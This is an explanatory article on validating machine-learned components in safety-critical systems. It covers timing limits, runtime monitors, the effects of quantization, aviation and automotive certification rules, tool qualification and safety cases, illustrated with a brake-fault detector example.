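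Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, had less success with a GPU of the same family. They reserved half of its computing units for each of two networks and ran both as fast as possible. As the board approached its power limit of 20 watts, the GPU's clock speed dropped suddenly to about half, and results came late. Swami's network needed only a tenth of its time budget, which probably explains why he saw no such effect. Late results were far rarer on a larger board with a 50-watt limit, where the two networks had the same number of computing units each. A monitor that needed at most 5 ms may therefore need 10 if the power limit halves the clock speed.

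Measurements of these times can be wrong. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026), an embedded computer sent an electrical pulse for as long as each calculation lasted, and a longer pulse marked the start of the recording. Some calculations took up to 250 ms, so the analyser treated their pulses as the marker and matched the wrong measurements without warning. Lengthening the marker to one second fixed this.

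Because a complex program's worst-case running time is so uncertain, Burns and Littlewood apply to deadlines the idea of backing up a complex system with a simple one. Engineers measure the timing of the complex program and calculate the worst case of the simple one, which runs on separate hardware. If the complex program misses one deadline in 1,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the simple program can ever miss one, the pair fails at most once in 100 million hours. Burns and Littlewood argue that the two estimates can be treated as independent because they rest on different kinds of evidence. The simple program doesn't help if the engineers set the deadline too late.

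### What runtime monitors catch

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. In the brake, an operating-domain monitor would check whether speed and temperature are within the ranges the team has tested. An out-of-distribution monitor would compare incoming signals with the training data. A model-scope monitor would check the fault detector's calculations and outputs for signs that its answer is wrong.

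Different runtime monitors catch different failures, so one cannot replace another. For a system that finds the runway in camera images, Dario and colleagues use an operating-domain monitor that checks the aircraft's position and attitude with other sensors. Blurring an image changes neither, so the monitor cannot detect it. Checking whether an image resembles the training data is not enough either, because the system can still misread one that does.

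A monitor's performance depends on how many wrong answers it stops, how many it lets through and how many right answers it rejects. If a detector is wrong on 20 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 15 of those wrong answers along with 49 right ones, five dangerous errors remain and the system loses 49 useful answers.

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes one of the smallest monitors, which works in hardware next to a network that sorts photographs into ten categories. The monitor checks eight simple quantities, such as the contrast of the image and the network's confidence in its answer, and flags the image if any of them is outside the normal range for the category the network has chosen. It stores 720 bytes, uses about 0.15 watts and decides within two clock cycles, although this excludes calculating the eight quantities, which the prototype does in software.

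| Condition | Images flagged |
|---|---|
| Undamaged network, normal images | 1.0% |
| Damaged weights that lower accuracy by 50 to 74 points | 88.1% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 76.2% |
| One type of deliberate attack | 16.1% |
| Severe fog | 15.3% |
| House numbers, which fit none of the categories | 13.6% |

The monitor detects a damaged network well but unfamiliar images poorly. At 100 decisions a second, its 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces an average of one false flag every second. Sateesan and Dushku therefore wait for two flags among three successive decisions, but at that speed chance alone would still satisfy this rule about every 30 seconds. Requiring four flags among six would reduce false alarms to about one a day and give a 94 per cent chance of detecting even the least conspicuous damage within 12 decisions. A car at 100 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time. The calculation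 assumes that false flags are independent, but successive images from a moving car look alike, so real false alarms would probably come in clusters.

False-alarm rates can also rise in use. *RESCUE* (2026) describes a monitor for robots controlled by neural networks that was set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent but produced 26.5 per cent. The paper also examines whether the robot could still have recovered when the alarm came. In one test setting, every monitor was too late in more than half of the cases where this could be judged. The robots often passed the point of no return early, so even alarms at random times were usually too late. A monitor that detects most failures may therefore not prevent many of them.

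Monitors also take computing time from the system they protect, which delays the slowest responses most. On a server for language models, *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) found that checking one call in 16 reduced throughput by 20 per cent but made the 99th-percentile delay 2.4 times as long. Checking one call in 64 had no clear effect on either, but less frequent checks take longer to find an error. The server's monitor raised no false alarms in 144 checks, which shows only that its false-alarm rate is below 2.1 per cent.

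### A compressed model is a different model

A network with three million 32-bit weights takes up 12 megabytes. If the control unit has only 4 megabytes free, engineers can round the weights to 8 bits, which is called quantization. This shrinks the network to 3 megabytes and usually makes it run faster and use less energy.

Rounding a fault detector's weights can change its result. Suppose a detector calculates a score of 0.34a + 0.38b from two measurements, a and b, and reports a fault if the score is above 1. For a = 2 and b = 0.9, the score is about 1.02, so it reports a fault. If the team rounds the weights to 0.3 and 0.4, the score for the same measurements is 0.96, and the detector reports no fault.

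Comparing a model's accuracy before and after compression may not reveal that its answers have changed. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) describes three kinds of disagreement between a model and its compressed version: a right answer becomes wrong, a wrong one becomes right, or one wrong answer replaces another. If 20 answers out of 1,000 become wrong and 20 others become right, accuracy stays the same, although the brake detector may now miss 20 faults it used to catch. Research summarised in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found such changes in language models, and rounding to 4 bits did the most harm where the original model's confidence was already low.

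It is hard to predict how much quantization will change a model's behaviour. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), an 8-bit version of a chat model predicted ordinary text as well as the original, but its response fell into a different safety category for several per cent of prompts. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) likewise argues that good general quality does not justify skipping safety tests. These results apply most directly to teams that use language models to diagnose test recordings.

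*Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) produced pairs of networks with the same structure and similar scores whose results differed by up to 25 per cent after the networks' values were rounded. The researchers were looking for such pairs, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

Rounding a network's weights can also make it safer. In Sateesan and Dushku's tests with ordinary 32-bit weights, flipping ten random bits in memory once lowered accuracy by 73 percentage points, because a single flipped bit can turn a normal weight into an enormous one. With weights stored as 8-bit or 4-bit whole numbers, which have a limited range, even 500 flipped bits barely changed accuracy.

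The best approach is to compress the model first, then validate the compressed version on the processor it will use in the car. If the team has already validated the original, it can run stored recordings through both versions and compare their answers, which doesn't have to happen in real time. If the two versions agree on all of 3,000 independent recordings, the team can be 95 per cent confident that they would disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 similar recordings. Many of the recordings should contain faults, because recordings without faults can't show whether the compressed version misses faults that the original detected.

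### Would faster chips solve the problem?

If a new chip halved all the running times in the brake example, the controller and monitor would need at most 5.5 ms of their 10 ms and would easily meet the deadline. More memory would remove the need to compress the detector. Both upgrades cost money and use energy, but for small networks they are the simplest solution.

A chip that is faster on average may be no faster in the worst case. Much of its extra speed can come from caches and shared parts, which make timing harder to analyse. Burns and Littlewood would restrict such features in their simple program for this reason. In the NVIDIA test, the delay of almost 100 ms came from the rest of the computer, so a faster GPU would not have removed it.

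Faster computers allow more detailed simulations on the test bench and more runs in pure software. They do not shorten a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test, which runs in real time, so the only ways to finish HIL testing sooner are to add benches or run fewer tests.

Extra computing power may also do little to improve monitors. When Sateesan and Dushku had a more elaborate detector check 232 quantities instead of eight, the share of house-number images it flagged as unfamiliar rose only from 4.9 to 5.4 per cent.

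## What do certification bodies accept as evidence?

Even with a full set of test results, a manufacturer must convince a certification body that the results are sufficient. Aviation regulators have gone furthest in specifying the evidence they expect for machine-learned components. For most of the limits described so far, they ask the applicant to choose a target and justify it. They also currently exclude learned components from the most critical functions.

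### Why the standard for aircraft software does not fit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept airborne software on the basis of DO-178C. This standard grades software from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophic accident, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement, but they do not have to measure a failure rate. Their tests must run every statement at level C, take every branch at level B and, at level A, show that each condition in a decision can independently affect its outcome (modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC).

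The developer of a learned component cannot trace requirements to its weights, because no individual weight implements a requirement. Coverage is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can produce 100 per cent coverage.

DO-178C still applies to the program that runs the trained model on board, including its worst-case execution time. Existing rules therefore cover the real-time limit better than the other limits, although the timing of modern processors remains hard to analyse.

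### What EASA asks for

EASA asks for "learning assurance", which means the developer has to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, handles new inputs and tolerates small disturbances. EASA set out its objectives in a March 2024 concept paper, which it described as usable but not definitive guidance. The paper turns the V-model into a W by adding a second V for data, training and checks on the model.

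| EASA asks for | Limit it addresses | Who decides how much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A defined operating domain | Conditions that nobody listed | Applicant |
| Complete and representative data | Scarce failures, low coverage | Applicant, up to an unspecified "necessary level" |
| Bounds on generalisation | Accuracy that does not carry over to new inputs | Applicant, who must give a figure |
| Stable behaviour across the domain | Gaps between tested points | Applicant |
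| Explainability | Opaque models | Depends on the user and the risk |
| Proof that conversion for the aircraft did no harm | Compression, different hardware | Applicant |
| Recording and monitoring in use | Unforeseen failures, changing conditions | Applicant |

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that EASA specifies certain properties of the operating domain but gives developers no format or method for describing it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this description also guides data selection. If the brake team left out tyre type, the omission would therefore affect the training data as well as the tests, and the team could still formally meet every objective.

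### How complete is complete?

EASA suggests dividing the operating domain into small boxes and checking how much data each contains. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried this on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs include the difference in altitude (divided into 100 intervals), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 intervals each) and the time until they are closest (60 intervals). These four inputs alone form 6.1 million boxes. The team had 1.97 million rows of data, which could fill less than a third of the boxes even if every row fell into a different one.

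Stefani and colleagues therefore remove combinations that cannot become dangerous, such as a large difference in altitude seconds before the closest approach. This reduced the space by about 60 per cent. The method then lists the empty boxes so that engineers can test them. However, the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so adding one more input with four intervals would more than cancel the reduction.

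A box counts as covered if it contains one data point. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the system behaves correctly there. An applicant who chooses larger boxes can also reach 100 per cent with much less data, so an assessor has to examine the boxes as well as the percentage. Stefani and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which EASA and the aerospace company Collins sorted data by mission pattern and operating environment and judged the result by eye.

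### What a generalisation bound can show

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data already examined. The simplest kind uses test data that played no part in training. If the model's error rate on n independent test recordings is ê, its true error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most

ê + √(ln 20 / 2n).

About 600 recordings are enough to make the second term 5 percentage points.

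The calculation is much less favourable if the team relies on the training data, because it must allow for every model that training could have produced. For M possible models, the bound becomes

ê + √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n).

A network with three million 8-bit weights has 2^24,000,000 possible settings, so the team would need about 3.3 billion independent recordings for the same margin of 5 percentage points. More refined theories give better bounds, but a separate test set is usually far more informative.

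Even 600 recordings may be hard to get, because a detector meant for new control units would need each recording to come from a different unit. The bound also applies only to the average error, so a detector can meet it and still fail on ice.

EASA also wants evidence of stable behaviour across the whole domain, including rare combinations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot provide this, because no finite test set can show that a model is correct for every input. Proofs could provide some of the missing evidence, but current verifiers mostly prove robustness around individual inputs. EASA has supported a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods.

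### Opaque models and critical functions

EASA distinguishes explanations for developers and assessors from explanations for pilots and other users. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency expects additional safety measures when full insight into a model is impossible. It can therefore still approve an opaque model, for example if a conventional system limits what the model can do.

Applicants also have to record data for monitoring the system in use and for investigating accidents. These data can reveal problems that no test covered, but only after the system has entered service.

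The firmest restriction is that EASA will initially accept only components that learn offline from labelled examples, and only below levels A and B. A developer cannot obtain a lower level just by making the learned component a small part of a larger system. Under this policy, no amount of test data would therefore be enough to get a learned component accepted for a function at level A or B.

### Where the rules stand

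EASA already applies its objectives to individual projects while it writes formal rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

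EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more automated operations, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The detailed industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still a draft in late October 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the joint committee, gave a target date of 31 December for the standard, which the committee had earlier aimed to finish by June 2026, and June 2027 for supporting documents. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The first edition will cover only offline supervised learning, and only up to level C because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

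### Judging the process or the product

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. One of the first was a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is a level D function, meaning an error would have only minor consequences. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be acceptable, and the FAA made no concessions for the network being only part of a larger program.

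The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power, so Collins can presumably use the old algorithm to calculate the right answer for any number of test cases. A brake-fault detector has no similar source of right answers for faults that nobody has recorded.

The FAA also worries that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the range of inputs its data cover.

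The bearing studies show why an assessor needs both kinds of evidence. A test result of 99 per cent describes the finished model, but only the records of how the team divided its data show whether the result comes from data leakage. A team can also follow every step of a careful process and still produce a poor detector.

### Cars and general functional safety

Car makers work with several overlapping standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers those that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system does not recognise a white truck in snow. Developers following ISO 21448 look for dangerous scenarios, including unknown ones, and reduce the risk until it meets acceptance criteria that they have set and justified themselves.

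ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles throughout its life cycle. UL 4600, first published in 2020 for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no minimum mileage or general pass mark. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) adds guidance on methods but no mandatory requirements.

The ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI, which applies across industries, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional measures, and no known measures are sufficient for the third. The report is guidance, so a manufacturer cannot use it alone to certify a product.

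### Rules for the tools

Most of these rules concern learned components inside a machine. A validation model is not installed in the machine, so it falls under the rules for tools. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a separate area of EASA's work.

Tool qualification is a formal process for showing that engineers can rely on a tool's output. In aviation, DO-330 has five levels of qualification. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) explains that the level depends on the harm the tool could do to the software and on how critical that software is. A tool that writes level A flight code has to meet the strictest level. Tools that can only overlook errors need the most lenient level, except for some that engineers use to justify skipping other checks, which need the next level up.

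ISO 26262 takes a similar approach for cars. It requires the team to assess whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice. If they would almost certainly notice, the tool needs no qualification.

EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

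How this rule applies to the brake bench depends on how the team uses its detector. If a script selects the recordings and the detector only suggests a cause, an engineer can confirm each diagnosis before acting on it. If the detector selects the recordings, engineers check the ones it flags but not the ones it passes. To check those too, they would have to read every recording, and the detector would save them no work.

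A spot check is weak evidence that a fault detector works when faults are rare. If one recording in 10,000 is faulty and the detector passes everything, engineers who read 3,000 of the passed recordings still have a 74 per cent chance of finding no fault. Testing the detector on injected faults would be much better evidence.

The checks must also be independent in practice. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that the models often made the same mistakes, so having a second model confirm the first may add little. Human checks are not fully independent either, because an AI's explanations can make people more likely to accept its advice even when it is wrong. Freezing the tool's version makes its answers repeatable, but a detector that misses a fault will then miss it every time.

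### Safety cases and weak evidence

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so it can combine tests, simulations, proofs and expert judgement. The brake team might argue that its engineers don't need to read recordings that the detector passes.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
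|---|---|---|
| The detector finds injected faults | 299 faults found out of 299 | They may come from only a few control units |
| Injected faults resemble real ones | Comparison with old service records | Few records, all from earlier designs |
| The bench resembles the car | The same manoeuvres on a test track | Dangerous manoeuvres are missing |
| The team uses the version it tested | Version records, comparison runs | Small |

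All four claims have to be true for the argument to hold. If each is 95 per cent certain and they are independent, the argument is only 81 per cent certain. If the second claim is at most 50 per cent certain, so is the argument, however many injected faults the detector finds.

Critics object that a long document can hide such a weakness, especially when its authors want the system approved. For example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard.

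The objection is a good reason to distrust a safety case that nobody has challenged, but a checklist can also hide weak evidence, such as full coverage from a single test. A safety case at least gives an independent reviewer a specific claim to challenge, such as that injected faults resemble real ones. If the evidence remains weak, engineers can change the system, for instance by adding a simple, well-tested guard that limits what the learned component can do.

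It also helps to decide beforehand what evidence will be enough. Tan did this in a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that a finer calculation would give the same values did not meet the preset standard. The stress criteria therefore did not pass automatically, and the procedure referred them to an engineer.
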